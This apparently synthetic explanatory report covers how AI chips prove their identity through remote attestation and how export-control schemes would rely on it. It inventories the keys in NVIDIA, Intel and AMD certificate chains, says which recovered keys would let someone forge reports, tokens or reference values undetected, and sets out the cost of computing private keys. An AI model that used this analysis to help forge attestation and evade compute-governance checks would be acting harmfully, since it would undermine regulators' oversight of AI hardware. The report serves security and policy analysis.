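# Forged remote attestation from recovered AI chip identity keys

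## How an AI chip proves its identity to a distant verifier

Remote attestation is a procedure in which a device sends signed statements about its identity and software to a distant party, the verifier, who checks them and decides whether to believe them. Laptops and phones have had forms of it for years, but it is newer on AI chips. NVIDIA, the largest maker of the graphics processors (GPUs) that train and run large AI models, introduced it with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. It came as part of confidential computing, a feature for cloud customers in which a protected part of the processor, the trusted execution environment, isolates code and data from the machine's owner. Before sending a secret model to a rented GPU, a customer wants to know that the GPU is real and that its protections are on. NVIDIA promises cryptographic proof that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic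 NVIDIA firmware, the low-level software built into the device. Export-control officials now want similar proof.

A distant verifier receives only bytes over a network, and any computer can send the bytes for "genuine H100, current firmware". The message therefore has to include something that only the real chip can produce. AI chips use a digital signature for this.

### Keys, hashes, signatures and certificates

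A key pair is two related numbers. The owner keeps one, the private key, secret and gives the other, the public key, to anyone who asks. Software picks the private key at random and calculates the public key from it in a fraction of a second. Calculating the private key from the public key is supposed to take longer than anyone could wait. The public key completely determines the private key, so the only thing missing is a practical method of working it out.

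A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a file. Changing a single character in the file gives an entirely different hash, and nobody can feasibly build a second file with the same hash as the first. When a chip hashes its own firmware or security settings, the result is called a measurement. The manufacturer publishes reference values, which are the measurements that a genuine, approved version should give.

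The owner of a key pair signs a message by combining the message's hash with the private key to produce a short string called the signature. Anyone with the message, the signature and the public key can check whether the signature matches the other two. If it does, the signer had the private key, and the message has not been altered since it was signed. The check does not show what kind of machine signed the message or where that machine was.

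A public key doesn't identify its owner by itself, so an issuer signs a certificate, a small file that contains the key and a description of its owner. The issuer's own key may need a certificate too, so certificates form a chain that ends at a root key, which the verifier already trusts and keeps a copy of. The issuer can also revoke a certificate by announcing that it should no longer be trusted. Verifiers learn of revocations by checking the issuer's online status service.

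### One attestation from start to finish

*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public account of the attestation sequence on an NVIDIA chip. The researchers, from IBM and Ohio State University, pieced it together from patents, talks, and experiments on the one component whose source code NVIDIA has opened. Their account of what happens inside the chip is therefore partly inferred, but there is little doubt about the messages that pass between the chip and the verifier.

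Before any verifier is involved, NVIDIA burns a private key into the chip at the factory and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Each time the chip starts, it derives a second key pair for signing reports and uses the factory key to sign a certificate for the new public key. Both are device keys, meaning they belong to one chip, and the next section lists them with the rest of the chain. An attestation then runs roughly as follows.

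1. The verifier picks a nonce, a random number that it has not used before, and sends it to the server that houses the GPU. NVIDIA's nonces are 32 bytes long, enough that two will never coincide by chance. The driver, the host software that talks to the GPU, passes the number on to the chip.
2. The chip gathers its measurements. On the H100 there are 64 records, each with room for the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A further block identifies the driver and firmware versions. The chip signs all of this together with the nonce, and the signed message is the attestation report.
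3. The verifier collects the chip's certificates and checks the signature on each, up to the root. It throws away the root certificate that the driver supplied and puts its own copy in place, because a corrupt driver could otherwise deliver a complete false chain with a false root on top.
4. It asks NVIDIA's status service whether any certificate in the chain has lost its validity.
5. It checks the signature on the report against the public key in the chip's certificate, and compares the nonce in the report with the one it sent.
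6. It reads the version numbers, downloads NVIDIA's file of reference values for those versions, checks the signature on that file as well, and goes through the measurements hash by hash. One mismatch is enough for the verifier to conclude that the GPU is not in the expected state.

The order varies slightly, and on the H100 the verifier checks the certificates before it requests the report, but this does not affect the security the checks provide.

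Intel (2026), which runs its own verification service, prints a sample of the final output for two GPUs of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation. For each GPU, the output shows that the nonce matched, the report signature was verified, the certificate was valid, its revocation status was good, and the firmware matched its reference values. It also gives a different 48-digit device number for each GPU and one overall verdict for both. A customer or an official would normally look at that verdict and perhaps the device numbers, but few would ever handle the report that the chip signed.

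Intel's service normally forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's verification service and returns the result. It can instead check the evidence with a locally deployed verifier, but that verifier still gets its reference values and revocation answers from NVIDIA. The IETF, the internet's standards body, distinguishes between the attester (the device), the endorser (which vouches for the device) and the reference value provider (which supplies the approved measurements). In NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, which covers its networking chips, NVIDIA is both the endorser and the reference value provider. For GPUs, it is usually the verifier too. A government that relies on these results therefore depends on NVIDIA's keys and servers at nearly every step.

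### What each check establishes

Each check in the sequence addresses a different concern, so passing all of them looks like passing several independent tests. The table shows what passing each check normally establishes, and what it establishes if another machine also has the chip's private key.

| Check | What a pass establishes | If another machine has the private key |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate chain | NVIDIA issued this public key to a particular genuine GPU. | Still true of the key. But certificates are public files, and the other machine can send a copy. |
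| Revocation status | NVIDIA has not withdrawn its word. | The status stays "good" until someone finds out and tells NVIDIA. |
| Signature | The holder of the private key signed this exact report, and nobody has changed it. | "The holder" could now be either machine. |
| Nonce | The signing took place after the verifier's request, so the report is not an old one replayed. | The other machine can sign a new nonce as readily as the chip can. |
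| Reference values | The hashes in the report are those of approved firmware. | The hashes are numbers in a message, and the other machine can copy the approved ones. |

People probably overrate the last row most. A verifier sees only a list of hashes, not the firmware itself. It trusts that the hashes describe what is running because it assumes that a genuine chip measures honestly and that only a genuine chip could have signed the list. If something else could have signed it, a perfect set of measurements shows only that the signer had access to NVIDIA's published values.

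All five checks assume that the private key exists only in the chip, but none of them tests this. If the assumption holds, the certificate chain identifies whose key it is, the signature and nonce show that the chip has just used it, and the measurements are credible because they are signed. If a copy of the key exists outside the chip, all five checks can pass for a machine with no GPU in it.

Even a genuine attestation report covers only some of the software involved. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported that attestation still passed after they had altered the driver on the host machine and loaded it. According to the reply, the GPU signs measurements of its own fuses and firmware, including firmware that the driver loads onto it, but NVIDIA's check does not cover the driver itself. Evidence about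 the driver has to come from the server's main processor, which is attested separately with its own keys. This is one reason Intel recommends attesting the processor and the GPU together. The GPU's report can show that approved firmware is in place, but it does not record what the chip is computing, and an operator could run almost any workload on that firmware.

### Why tamper-resistant hardware does not help

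An AI chip's proof of identity depends entirely on its private key staying secret, so chip designers guard the key closely. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA burns a unique, unchangeable device identity key into fuses when it makes the chip. According to NVIDIA's patents, only one security processor inside the GPU can access the key, so neither the driver nor the server's owner can read it. (In an NVIDIA presentation, a different internal processor produces the reports, and the researchers do not settle which is correct.) NVIDIA's threat model, the list of attacks the design is meant to withstand, excludes attackers who open the chip package and probe the connections inside, because NVIDIA considers this highly impractical.

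All of these defences address key extraction, which means getting the private key out of the device that holds it, by physical attack or through a software flaw. Key recovery instead means calculating the private key from the public key in the certificate. The calculation runs on another computer and doesn't involve the chip, which can even be switched off. Fuses and access rules therefore can't prevent it, and the server's logs will show nothing unusual.

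Keeping the chip's certificates secret would do little to prevent forgery. A verifier needs the public key to check a signature, so the certificates go out with the chip's evidence to every verifier it deals with and to the services those verifiers use. An attacker who had received them once would already have a copy.

A fused key is permanent, which helps against tampering but also means that an owner who suspects someone has computed the key cannot put a new one in the same fuses. The certificate is also unlikely to expire in time to help. In Intel's sample result, the GPU's certificate chain expires on the last day of the year 9999, though the certificates on the reference values expire in 2027. If someone first computed the private key ten years from now, it would still match a valid certificate unless that certificate had been revoked.

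Whether anyone can do the calculation, and how much it would cost, depends on the signature scheme and on progress in quantum computing and mathematics, not on the hardware around the key.

### What AI governance wants from attestation

Proposals for governing AI through its hardware rely on advanced chips being physical, expensive and countable. To use these properties, an inspector or regulator would like to confirm certain facts about chips remotely.

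Attestation can show a distant verifier that a chip is genuine and of the stated model. If a data centre declares ten thousand GPUs, ten thousand valid reports with different device numbers would be good evidence that they exist. Attestation can also show that the chip runs approved firmware, which matters most when a control such as a usage limit or a location check is itself firmware that the owner might want to remove. The H100 refuses firmware that NVIDIA has not signed. But as Gu and colleagues point out, signed firmware can still have known flaws, or NVIDIA may have withdrawn it, so an outsider uses attestation to learn which version a chip has loaded.

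The verifier also has to check whether the chip is the registered unit, the same one that an exporter sold to a named buyer for a named site. The signature only links a message to a device number, so somebody has to keep a register that links the number to a buyer and a place.

Verifying a chip's location depends on verifying its identity. A common method is to time the reply to a message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond must have come from less than about 100 kilometres away. The timing limits how far away the sender can be, but a signature is needed to link the reply to a particular chip. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of such checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US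 Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to distinguish neighbouring warehouses.

As of early December 2026, the scheme that relies most directly on attestation is a company policy. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it will require "neoclouds" (newer cloud firms that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, but it has not said when the requirement will start. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* that the tool lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips, that its records feed audits by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, and that it already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA says that the tool runs the ordinary attestation sequence daily or on demand, and that NVIDIA's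 own verification service returns a pass or fail. To check location, the tool uses server telemetry and communication delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper chips, but NVIDIA describes it as running attestation only on Blackwell and the later Vera Rubin generation. Although Hopper chips such as the H100 can attest, the service seems to monitor them using data from software on the operator's own machines. A dishonest operator might find that data easier to falsify than a signature.

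The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress that is not yet law, is meant to detect chips diverted after export. In July lawmakers moved to add it to the annual defence bill along with two other export-control measures. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Senate Banking chair Tim Scott, the last lawmaker who needed to agree, gave his approval on 3 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act seems likely to become law, though the final text was not yet out.

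The Chip Security Act would allow regulators to rely on attestation but would not require them to. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered exports within a year of enactment. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or something physical. Periodic on-site audits would count, as would location pings, in which the chip itself signals where it is. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also lists "company attestations" as an option, apparently meaning written statements from companies rather than signed reports from chips. A recovered chip key would do little harm to a scheme based on audits and written statements.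 Location pings, however, would require some proof of which chip is answering, and a signature from a device key is the obvious candidate.

In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, publicly questioned whether pings are practical, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the act, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could do it. NVIDIA is about to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for a whole class of customers, which makes Foster's account easier to believe.

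The second of the three bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It also addresses Chinese firms' remote use of such chips in data centres abroad. It is less closely tied to attestation, since a sales ban can be enforced without signatures from chips, but anyone enforcing the remote-access part would want to know which chips are in which data centre.

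Two provisions of the Chip Security Act matter for forged attestation. The first would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip, which a verifier needs to connect a device number to a place and an owner. Rehman objects that the bill leaves this optional. The second creates a duty to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security when a security mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed where it should, including when there is evidence that someone has tried to "spoof" or "falsify" the mechanism. An attestation report signed with a recovered key would not trigger this duty, because the report would pass its checks and the chip it claimed to come from would show no signs of tampering.

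## Listing the keys in an AI server's certificate chains

An attestation report carries one signature, but a verifier that accepts it relies on about ten keys for a single GPU and about thirty for a full server. Each key, if recovered, would let someone falsify a different part of the result, so anyone judging the report needs the whole list. The simplest way to compile it is to work backwards from the final verdict, tracing each signature to the key that made it, then to the key that certified that one, and so on up to a root key the verifier already holds. The reference values, the revocation answers and the verdict itself are also signed, and each signature leads to further keys.

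Every certificate includes the type of key it certifies, so anyone with the file can look it up. Three types appear in the chains below. P-256 and P-384 are standard curves for ECDSA, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm, and the number is the length of the private key in bits. The security of RSA-4096 depends on the difficulty of factoring a 4,096-bit number into its two primes. RSA needs much longer keys than ECDSA for the same strength, so their bit counts are not comparable. P-256 is the easiest of the three to attack by any known general method, on either an ordinary or a quantum computer.

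A certificate lists both the type of key it certifies and the algorithm its issuer used to sign it. These are easy to confuse, and they can differ. SHA-384 often appears beside P-384, but it is a hash function and doesn't describe the key.

### How DICE gives each layer of firmware a key

Many of NVIDIA's chains follow the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) standard, in which each layer of firmware gets its own key, certified by the layer below. The process starts from a secret inside the chip that only the unchangeable boot code can read.

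1. When the chip powers up, the boot code hashes the first layer of changeable firmware. It mixes the hash with the secret through a one-way function, hands the result to that layer, and locks the original secret away until the next restart.
2. The first layer derives a key pair from the value it received. It then hashes the next layer and mixes that hash into a new value for it.
3. This repeats up to the last layer, whose private key signs the measurements.

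The value for layer n+1 is F(value for layer n, hash of layer n+1), where F is the one-way function. Altered firmware has a different hash, so it receives a different value and ends up with a different key. It cannot work out the key that the approved firmware would have had. Once the key pair changes, the old certificate no longer matches it, which the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data-centre hardware designs, calls "certificate deactivation". If the firmware stays the same, the derived key is the same after every restart, so rebooting a machine would not replace a key that someone had recovered.

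NVIDIA's clearest examples of certificate chains are for two networking devices that go into AI servers. *BlueField-3 Certificates* covers a network card with its own processor, and *ConnectX-8 Certificates* covers a simpler network adapter. Both chains have the same six levels.

| Level | Where the certificate comes from | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| L1 to L3 | NVIDIA ships them inside the device's firmware image. | NVIDIA's own root and intermediate authorities |
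| L4 | NVIDIA writes it into protected memory at the factory. | The identity of one device |
| L5 | The device creates it at each start. | The first changeable firmware; includes a hash of that firmware and the hardware configuration |
| L6 | The device creates it at each start. | The firmware that runs from then on; includes its hash |

The private key at each level signs the certificate at the next, and the L6 key signs the measurements, so L4, L5 and L6 each have a device key. The L4 key is the most useful to a forger because its holder could issue new L5 and L6 certificates with any firmware hashes. A firmware update replaces the L5 and L6 keys but not the L4 key.

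The number of levels depends on the product. NVIDIA gives the older ConnectX-7 seven levels, with firmware hashes in the top three, and went back to six for the ConnectX-9. An inventory made for one model can therefore miss a key on another. These network devices also have spare slots where customers can install their own certificate chains, so an auditor should check that the chain being audited came from slot 0, which holds NVIDIA's.

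NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* is the best source for the signature algorithm. It covers the switch tray of a GB200 rack, which connects the rack's GPUs to one another. Separate security chips protect the tray's management controller, its programmable logic chip, its processor's startup code and each of its two switch chips, and a sixth chip attests the operating system's boot software. All six sign with ECDSA P-384. According to NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026), the first five have DICE chains that end at an NVIDIA root, and customers cannot replace these chains with their own. Each tray therefore adds six device identities to the inventory, separate from those of the GPUs.

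### The GPU's own chain

NVIDIA has published less about its GPUs' certificate chain. Gu and colleagues found five certificates in the H100's chain. The root certifies an authority for the GPU model, which certifies a provisioning authority. The provisioning authority certifies the permanent identity key of one GPU, and that key certifies the attestation key that signs reports. A verifier gets the last two certificates from the GPU and the other three from NVIDIA's driver.

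The design looks like DICE. The GPU derives its attestation key from measurements it takes at startup, and Intel's sample result for a Blackwell GPU includes a check that the "fwid" in the certificate chain matches. "Fwid" is the DICE term for a firmware hash in a certificate.

The H100's identity and attestation keys are very probably P-384, because NVIDIA's documents show P-384 wherever they give a curve. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* for its revocation service, for example, prints a full response about a certificate for the GH100, the chip in the H100. A P-384 key signed the response, and the authority above it signed with a key of the same size, though both are company keys rather than keys inside a GPU. A customer with access to an H100 can check its key type by opening the certificates it returns.

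### Where Intel uses P-256 and AMD uses RSA-4096

A GPU's confidential-computing features work only with a CPU that also supports confidential computing. Intel offers SGX, which isolates part of an application, and TDX, which isolates a whole virtual machine. Of the two, only TDX works with GPUs. AMD's equivalent of TDX is SEV-SNP.

Intel (2020) describes the full SGX hierarchy. A root authority certifies two intermediates, one for machines with a single processor package and one for machines with several. The intermediates certify each machine's Provisioning Certification Key, or PCK. This device key certifies a separate attestation key that the machine has generated, and the attestation key signs the attestation report. The root, intermediate and PCK keys are P-256. The root certificate lasts until the end of 2049, the intermediate certificates last about 15 years, and a PCK certificate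 lasts about seven.

That specification dates from March 2020 and covers only SGX, so it does not show what TDX uses. But Intel now runs one certificate service for both. The service's documentation includes a sample PCK certificate, which contains a P-256 key when decoded. Intel supports this form of attestation on all its TDX products.

AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes a shorter chain that mixes two key types. The AMD Root Key and the intermediate AMD SEV Key are both RSA-4096, while the VCEK, the device key that signs reports, is ECDSA P-384. An RSA key therefore signs the certificate for each chip's P-384 key. Each product line has its own root, except that the processor line codenamed Siena shares the Genoa line's root. Recovering one AMD root key would not compromise product lines with a different root, whereas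 every Intel machine in the SGX hierarchy depends on the same root.

An AMD chip has a different Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) for each combination of firmware patch levels, so a list of device keys has to cover each chip at each patch level. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes an alternative key that AMD offers cloud providers. VLEK certificates come from a separate intermediate under the same kind of per-product root, so a verifier should check which of the two keys signed a report.

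The GB200 switch tray also contains a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip found in most servers and PCs, which attests the boot software. NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* (2026) traces the TPM's attestation key through an intermediate certificate authority at a manufacturing facility, then another at NVIDIA's headquarters, to an NVIDIA root. Keys at manufacturing sites are worth listing separately in an inventory because there are several and each can certify devices.

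The TPM also has an endorsement key, certified by the TPM's manufacturer. This key can only decrypt, not sign reports, but NVIDIA uses it to prove which TPM a machine has. NVIDIA's list does not give the key's type, but TPM manufacturers have commonly supplied RSA-2048 endorsement keys. If this key is one of them, it is much shorter than any of AMD's RSA keys.

The table puts the chains side by side. "Probably" marks a type inferred from NVIDIA's other documents.

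| Chain | Root key | Intermediate keys | Device key | Who can get the device certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX and TDX | P-256 | P-256 | P-256 | Customers with an Intel account and the machine's encrypted ID; verifiers |
| AMD SEV-SNP | RSA-4096 | RSA-4096 | P-384 | Anyone who knows the chip's hardware ID |
| NVIDIA H100 GPU | Probably P-384 | Probably P-384 | Probably P-384 | Anyone who can query the GPU; verifiers |
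| NVIDIA GB200 switch tray | Probably P-384 | Probably P-384 | P-384 | Anyone who can log in to the tray; verifiers |
| BlueField-3 and ConnectX-8 | Probably P-384 | Probably P-384 | Probably P-384 | Anyone who can query the device; verifiers |

### Who can obtain the public keys

The manufacturers' own certificates are public. Intel and AMD offer their roots for download. NVIDIA describes its Device Identity Services as a publicly accessible source of certificates, and the driver that supplies the H100's upper three certificates is free to download. NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* already lists the root and five intermediates for the switch tray of the Vera Rubin generation, and four of the intermediates are at the level closest to the devices. Anyone planning to attack these keys could have copied the certificates years in advance.

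Device certificates take more effort to list. AMD's server gives a chip's certificate to anyone who sends the chip's hardware ID. The IETF's *AMD key distribution service* shows a single web request fetching a real processor's P-384 certificate. The server has no function for listing chips, so an outsider must already know the ID. On AMD's newer processors, the ID is a random 8-byte number. Even if ten million of these chips existed, guessing one's ID would take nearly two trillion attempts on average. But the certificate contains the ID, so anyone who has received one certificate from a chip can request those for its other patch levels.

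This may include patch levels that do not exist yet. In one passage of its specification, AMD invites customers to fetch certificates before firmware releases so that upgrades go smoothly, but according to the specification's list of errors, the server rejects any patch level above the latest. If the first passage is correct, someone could download a chip's future public key today and start trying to recover the matching private key before the chip has used it.

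Intel has stricter requirements for retrieving certificates. According to Intel's *DCAP ECDSA Orientation*, every interface that returns PCK certificates requires an account key, while the other interfaces are open. The request must also include an encrypted identifier or a registration file from the machine. An NVIDIA GPU's certificate comes from the chip, so anyone who operates or rents the GPU can read it, as can every verifier that receives the GPU's evidence. On the switch tray, a user has to log in before reading the certificate.

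These restrictions would slow down an outsider trying to collect thousands of other people's public keys, but not an operator trying to fake evidence about its own machines, because the operator already has their certificates.

Intel and AMD documents also suggest that the secrets do not always exist only inside the chips. When the owner of a multi-processor machine registers it directly with Intel, Intel stores the machine's root keys and derives the PCK public key from them. The owner can instead choose a route in which Intel discards the root keys after use, and a flag in the certificate shows which route applied. AMD generates each VCEK certificate on request and keeps no stock of finished ones. Its servers must therefore hold data from which they can derive each chip's public key, very possibly a secret that would also yield the private key. Someone who broke into these databases would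 not need to recover keys mathematically.

### Keys that sign reference values, revocations and verdicts

The reference values and revocation answers that a verifier relies on arrive with signatures from company keys, which an inventory of chips would miss.

Intel signs its reference data on patch levels with a dedicated P-256 key. The root certifies this key directly, and the certificate lasts about seven years. AMD has no separate key for the basic version check because the patch levels are in the VCEK certificate, which the RSA-4096 intermediate key signs.

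NVIDIA uses separate root certificates for its reference values and its device identities. NVIDIA's *COSE Validation* describes three levels for its networking products: a root, an authority for each product, and the key that signs the file of approved hashes. The IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API* decodes the bottom certificate for the ConnectX-7 and finds a P-384 key valid from 2025 to the end of 2039. All three levels are public. GPU files use a different format, but Gu and colleagues found the same separation, with the verifier attaching its own local copy of a reference-value root. Someone who recovered only a reference-value key could make unapproved firmware look approved, but could not sign a report as a GPU.

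Revocation works differently at each company. Intel's root and its two intermediates sign their own revocation lists, so anyone with one of those P-256 keys could both issue certificates and publish lists that omit them. AMD's certificate format allows the RSA-4096 root, but not the intermediate, to sign revocation lists. NVIDIA answers each query live through a responder, a server with its own signing key.

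In the sample that NVIDIA prints, the responder's P-384 certificate was valid for three years, to 31 October 2026, and each answer was valid for a day. The certificate also carries an "OCSP No Check" marker, which means verifiers should not check whether the certificate itself has been revoked. The marker prevents an endless loop of queries, but a verifier that follows it would keep accepting a recovered responder key until the certificate expired. The authority that certified this responder also issued the H100 certificate in the query, which was for reference values. Under the internet standard, a responder must get its certificate from the authority whose certificates it reports on, so NVIDIA presumably has separate responder keys for device identities. Each answer includes the responder's public key, so anyone can get it by sending a query.

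The last key signs the verification result. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its verification service, the service issues the result as a signed token, a small file with the outcome of each check. NVIDIA publishes the matching public key at an open web address. NVIDIA's *Attestation C SDK* has a token-fetching function whose name includes "es384", the standard label for ECDSA on P-384. This is weak evidence that the tokens use that algorithm, but a token of this kind must state its algorithm in its header, so any recipient can confirm it. Someone with the private key could forge a token without a chip's key, which would be enough to deceive a customer who reads only tokens.

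NVIDIA announced that its reference-value, revocation and verification services would require account keys from 15 August 2025. In Intel's June 2026 instructions, the account key for NVIDIA's verification service is still optional, though strongly recommended. Either way, requiring an account does little to hide the public keys, since anyone can open one.

NVIDIA's firmware signing key is also easy to overlook, because it is not in the certificate chain behind an attestation report. The H100 loads only firmware signed with this key, but someone with the private key could make a genuine GPU load altered code. The GPU's measurements would then differ from the reference values, unless the altered code took some of those measurements.

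### One server with a CPU and eight GPUs

Intel recommends that customers have the processor and GPUs attested together, in which case one request can cover up to eight GPUs. Intel checks the processor's evidence, and NVIDIA returns a signed token for the GPUs. Intel verifies the certificate for NVIDIA's token, puts the token's contents in a larger token and signs the larger token. Dittakavi, Xia and Yu (2026), from Microsoft and Intel, have drafted a common format for such combined results on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

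An Intel server with eight H100s relies on about thirty keys. Intel's side has five: the root, one intermediate, the PCK, the attestation key and the key for patch-level data. The GPUs have 16 device keys, two each, certified under three shared NVIDIA authority keys. At least two more keys authenticate the reference values and one authenticates the revocation answers, and NVIDIA and Intel each use another key to sign a token. That makes 29, of which 18 belong to hardware in the server. The other 11 belong to Intel and NVIDIA, and most of them also serve many other customers.

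Intel's P-256 keys are the weakest type on this list. The root key is the most exposed because anyone can download its certificate for free, the certificate is valid for more than twenty more years, and every machine in the hierarchy sits below it. Installing newer GPUs would not change this. A customer would not notice the weakness from the attestation result either, because Intel's sample token gives expiry dates and revocation statuses for the GPU chains but has no field for key type.

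The P-256 keys matter more to a customer sending a secret model to the server than to an inspector counting its GPUs. The customer relies on the processor to set up the protected virtual machine and the encrypted channel to the GPUs, so the customer's security is only as strong as P-256. For the inspector, a false processor report does not produce a GPU signature, and forging one from the GPU's public key means attacking P-384. But if the inspector reads only Intel's combined token, the count also depends on the key that signed the token. The token's header gives that key's type.

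On an AMD server, which key is weakest depends on the method of attack. Against ordinary computers, AMD's RSA-4096 root and intermediate keys are weaker than the P-384 keys in the server's certificate chains. A quantum computer would reverse the order, because it needs fewer resources to break a 384-bit elliptic-curve key than a 4,096-bit RSA key. The customer would then have to worry first about the processor's and the GPUs' own keys.

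## What it costs to compute a private key from a certificate

To compute a private key from a certificate, an attacker has to solve a discrete logarithm on an elliptic curve for a P-256 or P-384 key, or a factoring problem for an RSA key. The certificate contains all the numbers the attacker needs, and checking a proposed answer takes an instant. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard, but cryptographers trust them because decades of attempts to solve them on ordinary computers have failed. A large quantum computer would solve both, and in December 2026 signs appeared that AI companies had found a faster attack on elliptic curves that doesn't need one.

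### Discrete logarithms and factoring

An elliptic curve, as cryptographers use the term, is the set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Both x and y are whole numbers below a large prime p, and every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by p. A fixed rule combines any two points on the curve to give a third. Mathematicians call this addition because it follows the same laws as adding numbers. Each standard curve comes with a published starting point G. The owner of a key picks a secret whole number d, adds G to itself d times, and publishes the result:

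Q = dG

Here d is the private key and Q is the public key. Computing Q is quick even though d has nearly 80 digits on a 256-bit curve. The owner repeatedly doubles G to get 2G, 4G, 8G and so on, then adds the multiples of G whose coefficients sum to d, at most 256 of them. Finding d from G and Q is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem.

The best general method on an ordinary computer is Pollard's rho. The attacker computes points of the form aG + bQ, with known a and b, until two of them are equal. If aG + bQ = a′G + b′Q, then d = (a − a′)/(b′ − b) modulo n, where n is the number of different multiples of G. A match appears after roughly √n points, which takes about 2¹²⁸ additions on a 256-bit curve, so cryptographers rate P-256 at 128 bits of security and P-384 at 192.

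*Brace for impact* (Dallaire-Demers, Doyle and Foo, 2025) collects the public records for this kind of attack. The record on a general curve over a prime field is about 112 bits, set by a team using thousands of PlayStation 3 consoles. That computation takes about 7 × 10¹⁶ additions, and P-256 would take about 5 × 10²¹ times as many.

An RSA public key consists of a modulus N, which is the product of two secret primes p and q, and an exponent e. The private key is the number d for which e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). With the toy primes p = 61 and q = 53, N is 61 × 53 = 3233 and (p − 1)(q − 1) is 60 × 52 = 3120. If e is 17, d is 2753, because 17 × 2753 = 46,801, which is 15 × 3120 + 1.

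To sign a message whose hash is 2790, the owner raises 2790 to the power 2753 and takes the remainder modulo 3233, which is 65. The verifier raises 65 to the power 17 modulo 3233, gets 2790 back, and accepts the signature. An attacker who sees only 3233 and 17 needs 3120 to work out d, and gets it by factoring 3233 into 61 × 53. Anyone can factor 3233 by hand, but the modulus in AMD's root certificate has more than 1,200 digits.

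RSA keys have to be much longer than elliptic-curve keys because factoring methods for ordinary computers scale much better than Pollard's rho.

### How Shor's algorithm turns both into finding a period

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that solves both problems. It converts each into a search for a period, the interval at which a sequence repeats.

For RSA, the toy modulus 3233 can serve as the example again. The remainders of the powers of 3 modulo 3233 are 3, 9, 27, 81 and so on. They reach 1 at the 260th power and then repeat, so the period is 260. Halfway through, 3¹³⁰ leaves 794. Squaring it gives 3²⁶⁰, which leaves 1, so 3233 divides 794² − 1 = 793 × 795. It divides neither 793 nor 795, so each of them is divisible by one of the two primes. The greatest common divisor of 793 and 3233 is 61, and that of 795 and 3233 is 53.

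Some starting numbers fail. For example, the powers of 2 have a period of 780, and their halfway value is 3232, which is equivalent to −1 and so gives no factor. The attacker then tries another starting number.

For elliptic curves, the attacker looks at xG + yQ for all pairs of whole numbers x and y. Since Q = dG, where d is the private key, this equals (x + dy)G. Raising y by 1 and lowering x by d leaves the result unchanged, so the pattern repeats in steps that contain d. For example, on a toy curve with 31 points and d = 12, the pairs (20, 3) and (8, 4) have x values that differ by d. Both pairs give 25G, because 20 + 36 and 8 + 48 both equal 56, which is 25 more than 31.

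An ordinary computer can list these values too, but for a real key it would never reach the point where they repeat. A quantum computer finds the period in three steps.

1. It puts its input register into a superposition, a state that combines all possible inputs, and computes the function on all of them in one pass.
2. It measures the output. This selects one value at random and leaves in the register only the inputs that produce it. Those inputs follow the repeating pattern.
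3. Reading the register at this point would give a single random input and no information about the pattern. The machine therefore applies a quantum Fourier transform first. This makes the possibilities interfere, so that nearly all of them cancel out and the measurement gives a number related to the period. An ordinary computer calculates the key from it.

The first step takes nearly all the computing resources, because the quantum computer has to do arithmetic on numbers hundreds or thousands of bits long without losing the superposition.

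### What a quantum computer would need

Researchers measure these computations in logical qubits and Toffoli gates. A logical qubit is a reliable unit of quantum memory built from many error-prone physical qubits. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1. These gates are slow on an error-corrected machine, so their number largely determines the running time.

For years, the standard estimate for computing a P-256 private key was 2,330 logical qubits and 1.26 × 10¹¹ Toffoli gates, based on a circuit that Roetteler and colleagues published in 2017. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) formalises that estimate in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It proves that a quantum algorithm with these resources returns the private key with probability of at least two-thirds. This makes the estimate more reliable, but newer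 circuits need far fewer resources.

Designers can use fewer qubits by using more gates. Chevignard and colleagues reduced the requirement for P-256 to 1,193 logical qubits, but according to Dallaire-Demers and colleagues, this takes 22 separate runs of about a trillion Toffoli gates each. That would be much slower on any machine now planned, and the extra gates also require stronger error correction, which uses more physical qubits.

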